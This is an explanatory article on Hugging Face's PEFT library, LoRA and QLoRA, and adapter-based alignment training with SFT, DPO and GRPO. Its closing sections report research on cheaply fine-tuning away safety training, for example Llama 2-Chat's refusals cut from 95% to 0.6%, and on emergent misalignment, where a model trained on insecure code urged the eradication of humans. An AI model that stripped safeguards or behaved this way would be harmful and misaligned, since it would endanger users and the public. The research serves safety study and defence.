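# The Hugging Face PEFT library: LoRA and other adapters in AI alignment work

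## How LoRA works and how the PEFT library came to package it, up to early 2023

PEFT is an open-source Python library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for training and running them. It lets users adapt a large neural network to a new purpose by training a small number of added parameters, without changing the network's original weights. The name is short for "parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the general term for such methods. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021.

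A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Much of the work in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, involves fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune models to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and sometimes they train a fault into a model on purpose to study it. The cost of fine-tuning therefore strongly affects who can do this work and on which models.

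### What full fine-tuning costs

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. At each training step the software runs some examples through the network, measures the error, and computes each weight's gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. In 32-bit arithmetic each number takes four bytes, so a weight, its gradient and its two averages take 16 bytes together.

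Training every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model with the Adam optimizer takes about 112 GB of memory, not counting the intermediate results held while computing the gradients. Mixed-precision training, which pairs 16-bit working copies with a 32-bit master copy of the weights, needs about the same amount. Nvidia's A100, a large data-centre GPU of the early 2020s, had at most 80 GB. Running the same model takes far less memory because frozen weights need no gradients or Adam averages. At 16 bits per weight, the model fits in about 14 GB. Nearly all of the difference comes from training every weight, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the memory for Adam's averages as one of the main reasons for LoRA.

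Full fine-tuning also takes a lot of storage, because every fine-tuned model is a complete new copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that storing a hundred versions, one per task, of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, would take about 35 TB.

### Earlier ways of training less

Several research groups had already looked for ways to train fewer parameters. In 2019, Houlsby and colleagues proposed bottleneck adapters, which are small new layers inserted into each block of the network. Each new layer reduced its input to a few numbers, applied a simple nonlinear function and expanded the result to the original size. Training changed only these layers. They slowed the model down, because a GPU has to process the extra layers one after another. When Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model, on single short inputs, bottleneck adapters slowed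 it by 21 to 30%. With 32 longer inputs at a time, the slowdown was only 2 or 3%.

Three methods from 2021 kept the network's weights unchanged and trained vectors that act like a prompt. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Prompt tuning adds a few extra embeddings to the input and trains those. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* points out that a person cannot read them, because they don't correspond to real words. For an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, a five-token prompt has 20,480 trained numbers. P-tuning also trains artificial embeddings, but it produces them with a small auxiliary network and lets the user place them somewhere other than the start of the input. Prefix tuning trains vectors for the artificial tokens at every layer of the model.

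These methods all take up input space that the task could otherwise use. They were also awkward to train. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply with more than 256 artificial tokens when they trained only input embeddings, and with more than 32 when they trained vectors at every layer.

### The LoRA update

LoRA works on the weight matrices themselves. Let W be one such matrix, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning would add to it a matrix of changes just as large. LoRA builds the change from two thin matrices instead:

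W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and users typically choose a small value such as 8 or 16. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it takes only r(d + k) numbers to specify. Given an input x, the layer computes Wx as before and adds (α/r)BAx. Multiplying by A reduces x to r numbers, and multiplying by B expands them to the full width of the output. The adapter can therefore shift the layer's output in at most r independent directions.

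A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models of about 7 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B together hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many. Doubling the rank doubles this count. LoRA saves memory because gradients and Adam's averages exist only for the numbers in A and B.

Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the frozen base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B depends on A and the gradient for A depends on B. With random values in A, the first step changes B and the second starts to change A, while W stays fixed throughout.

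The constant α controls the strength of the adapter's update. Dividing α by the rank r reduces the need to retune the learning rate (the size of each training step) when r changes. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and kept it fixed.

Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a task requires has a low rank, so a low-rank update could be enough. They based this on earlier findings that fine-tuning can succeed even when it is confined to a small random subspace of a model's parameters. Their tests on GPT-3 supported the guess. They adapted the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each block's attention layer, which determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, rank 1 gave 73.4% accuracy and rank 64 gave 73.5%. They then compared the directions that a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter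 had learned. The two adapters overlapped well only in the strongest direction, and the researchers took the rest to be mostly noise.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also gives some idea of what an adapter does to a model. For a rank-4 adapter on one query matrix, the base matrix had a magnitude of 0.32 along the directions the adapter used, while the adapter's own update had a magnitude of 6.91. Along random directions, the base matrix's magnitude was 0.02. The directions the adapter used were therefore already present in the base model, though faint, and the adapter amplified them about twentyfold.

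On GPT-3, LoRA matched or exceeded the accuracy of every other method Hu and colleagues tried. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8% on WikiSQL, while LoRA scored 73.4% with 4.7 million trained parameters and 74.0% with 37.7 million. Results varied by about half a point between runs, so these scores are effectively tied. Bottleneck adapters came close at 73.2%, but prefix tuning scored 70.1% and training only the input embeddings scored 63.1%. LoRA's main advantage over bottleneck adapters was speed, because a user can add BA into W after training and run a model no slower than the original.

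LoRA also reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and, at rank 4, the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. GPT-3's 175 billion weights occupy about 350 GB at two bytes each, so almost all of the remaining training memory held the frozen model. LoRA does not shrink the frozen model; that requires quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

These tests used narrow tasks: writing database queries, summarizing chats, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, they thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a different language from the one the model had learned from.

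### From four papers to one library

The methods came from different research groups, and Microsoft released its own LoRA code with the paper. Hugging Face already maintained Transformers, a widely used library for loading and running language models, so it was well placed to offer the methods through a single interface. It created the PEFT repository on 25 November 2022, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, and published the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It announced the library in February 2023 in a post on its blog titled *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning using PEFT*.

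Version 0.0.1 of PEFT credits Sourab Mangrulkar and Sylvain Gugger as authors; Lysandre Debut, Younes Belkada, Sayak Paul and Benjamin Bossan were added later. Its description on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, is titled *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* and lists four methods: LoRA, prefix tuning, P-tuning and prompt tuning. It does not include bottleneck adapters. LoRA was more practical than P-tuning or prompt tuning from the start, because models trained with those two methods could not yet use the standard Transformers function for generating text.

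Mangrulkar and Gugger measured GPU memory on a single 80 GB A100 for three base models:

| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with some data moved to CPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0_3B (3 billion parameters) | 47.14 GB | 14.4 GB | 9.8 GB |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 (7 billion) | out of memory | 32 GB | 18.1 GB |
| mT0-XXL (12 billion) | out of memory | 56 GB | 22 GB |

The 47 GB for T0_3B is close to the 16 bytes per parameter calculated above. The figures in the LoRA column come to between four and five bytes per parameter, which suggests that the frozen weights were still stored in 32-bit form and that memory use could have been reduced further.

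Mangrulkar and Gugger's main example was a LoRA adapter for T0_3B that sorted tweets into complaints and other messages. The adapter took up 19 MB, compared with 11 GB for the base model. It scored 0.863 on a public leaderboard where another model, Flan-T5, scored 0.892 and human volunteers scored 0.897. They called this comparable to the state of the art and noted that they had not tuned the settings. But the leaderboard did not include a fully fine-tuned T0_3B, so its figures don't show how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning on that model. A smaller example, which labelled the fields in scanned forms, did compare the two methods. LoRA trained 0.62% of the parameters and scored 0.777, against 0.786 for full fine-tuning.

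PEFT's developers were already considering alignment training in version 0.0.1. The same page had an entry for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a score that stands in for human preferences, though the entry contained only the word "ToDo".

### What the code does

The basic steps have changed little since that first package. This is how they look with a current version of the library and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta:

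```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from peft import LoraConfig, get_peft_model
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B")
config = LoraConfig(r=8, lora_alpha=32, target_modules=["q_proj"])
model = get_peft_model(model, config)
# train here, with any PyTorch training loop
model.save_pretrained("output_dir")
```

The user first creates a configuration object, whose class, `LoraConfig`, selects the method and whose fields set the rank, α and the layers to adapt. In Llama models, the query matrix is named `q_proj`. Listing `q_proj` among the layers to adapt covers the query matrices in all 16 blocks, because PEFT matches every layer whose name ends that way.

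`get_peft_model` then replaces each matching layer with a new one that contains the original layer and a new A and B, and it freezes every original weight. Hugging Face's *Quicktour* warns that this alters the model in memory and does not make a copy. In the documentation's example, 524,288 of about 1.24 billion parameters are trainable, or 0.04%. This matches the formula, since each of the 16 query matrices is 2048 by 2048 and at rank 8 needs 8 × (2048 + 2048) = 32,768 trainable parameters.

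Training works with an ordinary loop in PyTorch, the standard framework for this work, or with Hugging Face's own trainer. The optimizer receives only the parameters that are still trainable.

Saving a PEFT model writes only the adapter, in two files. `adapter_model.safetensors` contains the trained weights, and `adapter_config.json` contains the settings, including the name of the base model. For OPT-350M, another small model from Meta, `adapter_model.safetensors` is 6.3 MB, compared with roughly 700 MB for the full model's weights.

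To load an adapter, the software reads the base model's name from the settings file, fetches that model and attaches the adapter to it, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes. The small adapter file is useless without the base model, because A and B hold a correction to that model's weights. A later edition of the PyPI description added a reminder next to the 19 MB example that the user still has to load the full-size model.

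Because the base weights never change, the user can also switch the adapter off and immediately get the original model back. Hugging Face added a command for this, `disable_adapter()`, in version 0.2.0, and the release notes describe its use in RLHF as exciting. RLHF normally keeps two models in memory, the one being trained and a fixed reference model that keeps the first from drifting too far. With an adapter, one copy of the weights can serve as both, because the software can turn the adapter on for the trained model's output and off for the reference model's.

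## Training, combining and serving adapters on modest hardware, from 2023

LoRA removed most of the memory that training needs beyond the model itself, but the frozen weights still had to fit on the GPU. At 16 bits each, the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take 130 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 can hold. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model of that size on a single 48 GB GPU with QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights in 4 bits and trains a 16-bit LoRA adapter on top of them.

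### Training through 4-bit weights

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. It divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block of 64, which brings them all between −1 and 1, and stores the index of the nearest level. It also stores the divisor, called the quantization constant, to undo the scaling later. Small blocks limit the damage from outliers, because one unusually large weight squeezes only the other 63 in its block towards zero.

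The weights of a trained network are roughly normally distributed around zero. With evenly spaced levels, most weights would share the few levels near zero, and the outer levels would be almost unused. The 4-bit NormalFloat type (NF4) therefore takes its levels from the quantiles of a normal distribution, so that each level represents about the same number of weights. The three levels around zero are −0.091, 0 and 0.080, while the two highest are 0.723 and 1. Because zero is itself a level, entries that are exactly zero have no rounding error.

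Dettmers and colleagues tested the assumption that weights follow a bell curve on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. About 7.5% of its units had weights that failed a test of normality, compared with the 5% expected by chance. They also compared 4-bit formats across several model families by perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text. Average perplexity was 27.41 for NF4, 29.48 for the better of two 4-bit floating-point formats, and 34.34 for 4-bit integers.

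The quantization constants also take up memory. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Double quantization compresses these constants to 8 bits each, in groups of 256 that share one 32-bit constant. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

QLoRA leaves the 4-bit weights fixed. A typical gradient step is far smaller than the gap between two 4-bit levels, so rounding would erase it. Whenever a layer runs, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits, multiplies the input by them and adds the adapter's contribution. It converts them again on the backward pass, because the error signal has to pass through each frozen layer to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Because the adapter trains against a model that already contains the rounding errors, it can learn to compensate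 for some of them.

Memory use also peaks briefly, especially when a batch contains a long input, and a peak can crash a run that otherwise fits. Paged optimizers move Adam's averages to the computer's main memory during a peak and bring them back for the next update. Without paging, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA did not quite fit on a 24 GB GPU. Dettmers and colleagues saw no slowdown when they trained the 65-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 16, but they did not establish when paging does slow training.

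According to the QLoRA paper, full fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 GB of memory, while QLoRA takes less than 48 GB. The 780 GB works out to 12 bytes per parameter, enough for 16-bit weights and gradients and Adam's two 32-bit averages. The 4-bit weights and their quantization constants account for about 34 GB of QLoRA's total. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the base weights took 5,048 MB and a typical adapter 26 MB. Shrinking the adapter would save almost no memory, so the researchers put adapters on every linear layer. They found this was necessary to match full fine-tuning, which the then-standard practice of adapting only the query and value matrices did not do.

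The evidence that 4-bit training preserves accuracy is stronger for small models. QLoRA matched full fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion parameters. It scored 60.9 on an instruction-following test at 11 billion, against 62.0 for full fine-tuning. On LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA only with 16-bit LoRA, because full fine-tuning at the larger sizes needed more than one server. QLoRA averaged 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 16-bit LoRA averaged 53.0%.

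### The Guanaco chatbots

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train the Guanaco family of chatbots, an early example of alignment training on modest hardware. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 9,209 conversations from OpenAssistant, a dataset in which volunteers wrote and ranked the replies. They kept only the top-ranked replies and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without reinforcement learning. The 33-billion-parameter model took less than 12 hours to train on a 24 GB consumer GPU, and the 65-billion-parameter model took 24 hours on one professional GPU.

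GPT-4, acting as judge on 80 prompts, gave the largest Guanaco model 99.3% of the score it gave ChatGPT. This well-known figure has a margin of error of 4.4 points, and GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first. Human raters on the same prompts preferred Guanaco to ChatGPT by a clear margin, but on a larger set of 953 prompts, GPT-4 put ChatGPT slightly ahead. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, Guanaco scored 62.2%, compared with 63.4% for the untuned LLaMA model it came from.

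The choice of data mattered more than its quantity. A 65-billion-parameter model trained on FLAN v2, a much larger collection of academic tasks, did better on MMLU but reached only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score as a chatbot. The OpenAssistant project's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on the same conversations with RLHF, scored 94.9%, against 97.8% for the Guanaco of that size, a difference within the margin of error. On this test, a day or less of supervised training on one GPU did about as well as RLHF.

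### SFT and DPO with adapters in TRL

Dettmers and colleagues built QLoRA into Hugging Face's software, where several libraries divide the work. Transformers loads the model. bitsandbytes, a library that Dettmers maintains, holds the 4-bit weights and converts them to 16 bits when a layer runs. PEFT attaches the adapter, and TRL, Hugging Face's library of trainers, runs the training. A supervised run looks like this:

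```python
import torch
from peft import LoraConfig
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, BitsAndBytesConfig
from trl import SFTTrainer

quantization = BitsAndBytesConfig(
    load_in_4bit=True,
    bnb_4bit_quant_type="nf4",
    bnb_4bit_use_double_quant=True,
    bnb_4bit_compute_dtype=torch.bfloat16,
)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf", quantization_config=quantization
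)
trainer = SFTTrainer(
    model=model,
    train_dataset=dataset,
    peft_config=LoraConfig(r=32, lora_alpha=16, task_type="CAUSAL_LM"),
)
trainer.train()
```

TRL's trainer calls `get_peft_model` itself if it is given a `peft_config` argument; otherwise it tries to train the whole model. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* guide, QLoRA makes it possible to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a single consumer GPU. But the 4-bit weights alone take 35 GB, too much for the 24 GB cards in the Guanaco work. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) still used the same recipe of NF4, double quantization and PEFT to train a model that predicts what a protein does from its sequence.

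DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page gives the loss, which the software averages over all pairs:

L = −log σ( β [ log( πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x) ) − log( πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. πθ is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and πref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how fast the loss falls as the two models diverge, so a larger β lets the trained model settle closer to the reference model.

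A new LoRA adapter doesn't change the model's output at first, so the two models give the same probabilities, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Hugging Face notes that in practice DPO widens the gap more by making rejected replies less likely than by making preferred ones more likely.

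Each pair needs probabilities from both models. As in RLHF, the software can get the reference model's probabilities by switching the adapter off, which saves the 14 GB that a second 16-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model would take. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* page describes the same use in torchtune, another fine-tuning library. The GPU still makes a separate pass for each model, so switching the adapter off doesn't reduce computation. TRL can also compute all the reference probabilities before training begins, which takes the second pass out of the training loop.

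The shortcut can give the wrong reference model when a run starts from an SFT adapter. DPO normally follows SFT, and its reference should be the model that SFT produced. If DPO continues to train the SFT adapter, switching that adapter off also removes the effect of SFT and leaves only the base model. The loss then measures drift from a model that may not follow instructions.

An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists three remedies. The first, loading two complete models, each with the SFT adapter, works but wastes memory. The second is to merge the SFT adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top, so that turning off the new adapter gives the SFT model. With QLoRA, the user must convert the base model back to 16 bits before the merge, then either accept the larger model or quantize it again. The third is to load the SFT adapter twice under different names,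 train one copy and keep the other as the reference, which needs memory for only one extra adapter. In TRL 1.10, Hugging Face defines the default reference as the model as it was before DPO training began, which is the right one for a run that starts from an SFT adapter.

### PPO and the move to GRPO

PPO (proximal policy optimization) was the usual algorithm for RLHF before DPO. The model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely while penalizing drift from the reference model. A simple setup holds three large networks in memory: the model in training, the reference model and the reward model. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, their weights take 42 GB in total.

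TRL can run the model in training, the reward model and the reference model from one 14 GB base model. The user completes SFT, trains a reward adapter on preference data, and then trains a new adapter with PPO. During PPO, the software turns on the new adapter to write a reply and the reward adapter to score it. It turns both off to get the reference probabilities. Because both adapters must use the same base weights, the reward model cannot be larger than the model in training. Hugging Face marks the feature as experimental and warns that nobody has extensively tested whether such training converges.

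StackLLaMA, a worked example that Hugging Face published in April 2023, showed the whole sequence of SFT, reward modelling and PPO on an open model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It used questions and answers from Stack Exchange and trained LoRA adapters on an 8-bit base model.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the library's first stable version on 31 March, describes a move from PPO to DPO and then to methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer often provides the score, so no reward model has to be held in memory. TRL's stable trainers now include SFT, DPO, reward modelling and GRPO, while PPO is in the experimental part of the library.

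Adapters remained in use through these changes. Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other training libraries and found that eight of the nine supported LoRA and five supported QLoRA. Only PipelineRL, which is built for maximum throughput, did not support LoRA.

### Safety adapters generated on demand

Storing each behaviour in a small adapter file suits a developer who wants different safety rules for different users, for example by age or country. But the number of adapters grows quickly if each combination of policies needs its own, since eight optional policies give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, trained one network that produces the adapter for any combination.

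Their network takes the text of each safety policy as input, ignores any policies the developer has switched off, and outputs the matrices A and B for a frozen reasoning model. To keep the output small, every layer of the reasoning model uses the same pair of matrices for a given type of weight. They first had the reasoning model answer harmful prompts with various policies included in the prompt. They then trained the network, first with SFT and then with DPO, so that the reasoning model would reproduce those answers using the generated matrices, without the policies in its prompt. The reasoning models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their frozen weights take about 3 and 14 GB in 16-bit form.

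Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies harmful text, judged the answers on held-out prompts:

| Method | Safe answers, 1.5B model | Safe answers, 7B model | Models needed for n policies | Average tokens per query, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8% | 80.0% | 1 | – |
| Policies written into each prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 1 | 2,082 |
| Separate training for each combination | 84.5% | 97.0% | 2ⁿ | 633 |
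| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% | 1 | 577 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the generated adapter and separate training perform about equally well on safety, so the generated adapter's advantage is that it needs fewer models and a shorter prompt. Disabling policies gave mixed results. When Pathmanathan and Huang disabled the policies on misinformation and privacy, the number of answers that reasoned about misinformation fell from 266 to 61, and the number for privacy fell from 172 to 81. Reasoning about sexual content, whose policy stayed on, barely changed. But when they disabled the policies on privacy and sexual content, the number of answers that reasoned about misinformation rose from 266 to 359.

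Disabling a policy also did not make the model comply with every request the policy covered. After the SFT stage alone, the 7-billion-parameter model still answered 91% of the held-out prompts safely with the relevant policy off. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this partly to the base model's training, which had already taught it to refuse requests in categories such as violence.

### Merging, combining and serving adapters

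PEFT's `merge_and_unload()` adds an adapter's update to the base weights and removes the separate matrices. The merged model runs at the base model's speed and, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, loads like any other Transformers model. However, the user has to store a full-size model and can no longer turn the adapter off. A QLoRA adapter is trained on weights rounded to 4 bits, so merging it into the original 16-bit weights applies it to a slightly different model. Hugging Face therefore recommends converting the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and merging the adapter into those.

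Users can also combine several adapters for the same base model without training again. The simplest way is a weighted sum of their updates. PEFT can compute the sum exactly by stacking the adapters' matrices side by side, but the ranks then add up: two rank-8 adapters make one of rank 16. Its `linear` option keeps the rank at 8 by adding the A matrices together and the B matrices together. This is only an approximation, because

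(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither adapter.

Even an exact sum of two adapters can work poorly, because they may change the same weight in opposite directions and cancel out. TIES, a merging method from 2023, sets the smallest changes in each adapter to zero. For each remaining position, it picks the sign with the greater total magnitude and averages only the changes that have that sign. DARE, from the same year, deletes a random fraction p of each adapter's changes and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected total the same and leaves fewer changes to conflict. PEFT offers both methods. They reduce interference but discard part of what each adapter learned, and the user has to choose how much to discard. None of these methods guarantees that the combined model keeps both behaviours, so a developer who adds a safety adapter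 to a task adapter has to test the result for both.

A company that wants many variants available at once can leave the adapters unmerged. In 16-bit form, a hundred merged copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 1.4 TB, while one base model with a hundred 26 MB adapters takes less than 17 GB. Serving the variants quickly is difficult because a GPU is efficient only when it processes many requests together, and requests for different variants need different adapters.

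Punica, a serving system from 2023, solves this by splitting the calculation. It multiplies the inputs of all requests by the shared base weights in one operation, then uses a specialized GPU routine to apply each request's own A and B. S-LoRA, published shortly afterwards, extends the approach to thousands of adapters. It keeps them in the computer's main memory and copies only the ones needed for current requests to the GPU. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, includes multi-adapter serving as a standard feature, with the adapter specified in each request.

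Unmerged adapters add some computation to every token, and the first request for an adapter takes longer if that adapter is not yet on the GPU. All the adapters must also share one base model, so a developer who replaces that model with a newer one has to retrain every adapter.

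## Fine-tuning that removes safety training, and the defences against it, from late 2023

Cheap fine-tuning also helps people who want to undo a developer's safety training. Before Meta released the weights of its chatbot Llama 2-Chat in 2023, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes this training in detail but does not discuss what would happen if someone fine-tuned the released weights to remove the refusals.

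### The Llama 2-Chat experiment

In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish published *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They fine-tuned the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat to undo their safety training. A 2024 revision added results for Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. They used LoRA with the base weights stored in 8 bits, a method closely related to QLoRA. They used one GPU and spent less than $200.

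Lermen and colleagues mainly measured the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The altered 70-billion-parameter model refused five of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set. They thought AdvBench had significant limitations, so they also wrote 783 questions in seven categories of misuse, such as hacking. The original model refused 744 of these (95%), and the altered model refused five (0.6%). Software counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a person read every answer from the altered model and added any refusals the software had missed.

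The altered model also largely stopped refusing questions about copyright, a subject that the fine-tuning had not covered. With 103 copyright questions added, it refused 1.9% of all 886 questions, which implies about 12 refusals on copyright.

The model kept its general abilities. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text. Fine-tuning also worked better than a simple jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around refusals. With the jailbreak, the original models still refused 35 to 55% of the AdvBench requests.

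Lermen and colleagues did not publish the altered weights, the training data or the exact method. They concluded that safety training does not effectively prevent misuse once a developer releases a model's weights. They acknowledged that open weights make some research possible, but pointed out that a developer cannot recall a released model that turns out to be dangerous. They urged developers to test what fine-tuning can do to a model before releasing it. Later work further reduced the cost of such fine-tuning.

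LoRA reduced the computing power needed for the attack, but full fine-tuning removes refusals about as well. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), who propose a defence in *Safe LoRA*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on harmful examples with each method. After LoRA training, about 96% of the model's answers to harmful requests contained no refusal, compared with 95% after full fine-tuning.

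### What a low refusal rate leaves open

A model that no longer refuses can still give poor answers. For example, Lermen and colleagues published a sample newspaper article that was meant to deny the health risks of smoking but twice called smoking a dangerous habit. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so the danger depends on what the model could already do. Scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag show that the fine-tuning did no general damage, but they do not measure the quality of the harmful answers.

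Automatic safety measures can also score a broken model as a dangerous one. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data, then asked each model 1,840 harmful questions. The answers in two of the training sets were single letters or a plain yes or no, and models trained on them often answered the harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard, the classifier that judged the answers, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions, the measured share of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. A search for refusal phrases would also misclassify such replies, because a single letter contains no refusal phrase.

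Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models generally complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful. The researchers therefore recommend checking a model's coherence and its performance on its intended task as well as its safety.

Their models learned from harmless data, so the study doesn't directly test the altered Llama 2-Chat. Incoherence is an unlikely explanation there, since the model's general scores held steady. But a refusal rate of 0.6% doesn't show that the answers were competent, or that they gave users anything a web search would not. To find out, researchers have to compare people who attempt a task using the model with people who have only ordinary sources. Lermen and colleagues cited studies of biological threats by RAND and OpenAI, and described the potential for misusing the models of the time as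 limited. They warned mainly about more capable future models.

### Safety loss from harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that common, harmless datasets have this effect, though less strongly than harmful ones. Models without open weights are also vulnerable. In a policy brief on the same research, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) says that ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

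Hsu and colleagues repeated the harmless-data experiment with Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 general instructions and answers. The share of Llama 2-Chat's answers to harmful requests that contained no refusal rose from 3% to 87%, almost as high as after fine-tuning on harmful examples. But the answers were less harmful. GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the average was 1.06 for the original model, 2.25 after Alpaca and 4.66 after the harmful examples.

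Some later models lost much less safety during fine-tuning. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters refused only about 3 percentage points less often after fine-tuning on Alpaca at an ordinary learning rate. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, both 8-billion-parameter models typically finished training about as safe as they started. After training on school mathematics, however, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than before on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

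The way models refuse may explain part of the weakness. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama 3's replies to a thousand harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". When they trained models to give one fixed refusal to every harmful request, the models learned it within about 100 steps, as fast as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained this way memorizes a phrase without tying it to the content of each request, so later training easily overwrites it.

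In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA preserved less safety than full fine-tuning, even though it changes fewer parameters. They studied LLaVA, a model built by training the language model Vicuna to answer questions about images. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that each version did not refuse.

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
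|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before image training | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA, full fine-tuning | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Full fine-tuning on cleaned data | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| LoRA on cleaned data | 6.0% | 1.0% |

Llama Guard found 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's training data, which had looked harmless. When Zong and colleagues removed these examples and trained again, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave about the same results. The researchers suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including bad ones. This isn't a general rule, since the two methods did about equal damage in Hsu and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2-Chat.

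### Emergent misalignment in very small adapters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can do more than weaken refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers called for the eradication of humans. This effect, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour across unrelated subjects, is called emergent misalignment. A model with emergent misalignment may give dangerous advice even when the request is innocent, unlike a model that has only lost its refusals.

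LoRA made emergent misalignment easier to study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that two studies from 2025 produced it with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter can shift a layer's output in only one direction, so researchers can examine that direction to look for the cause.

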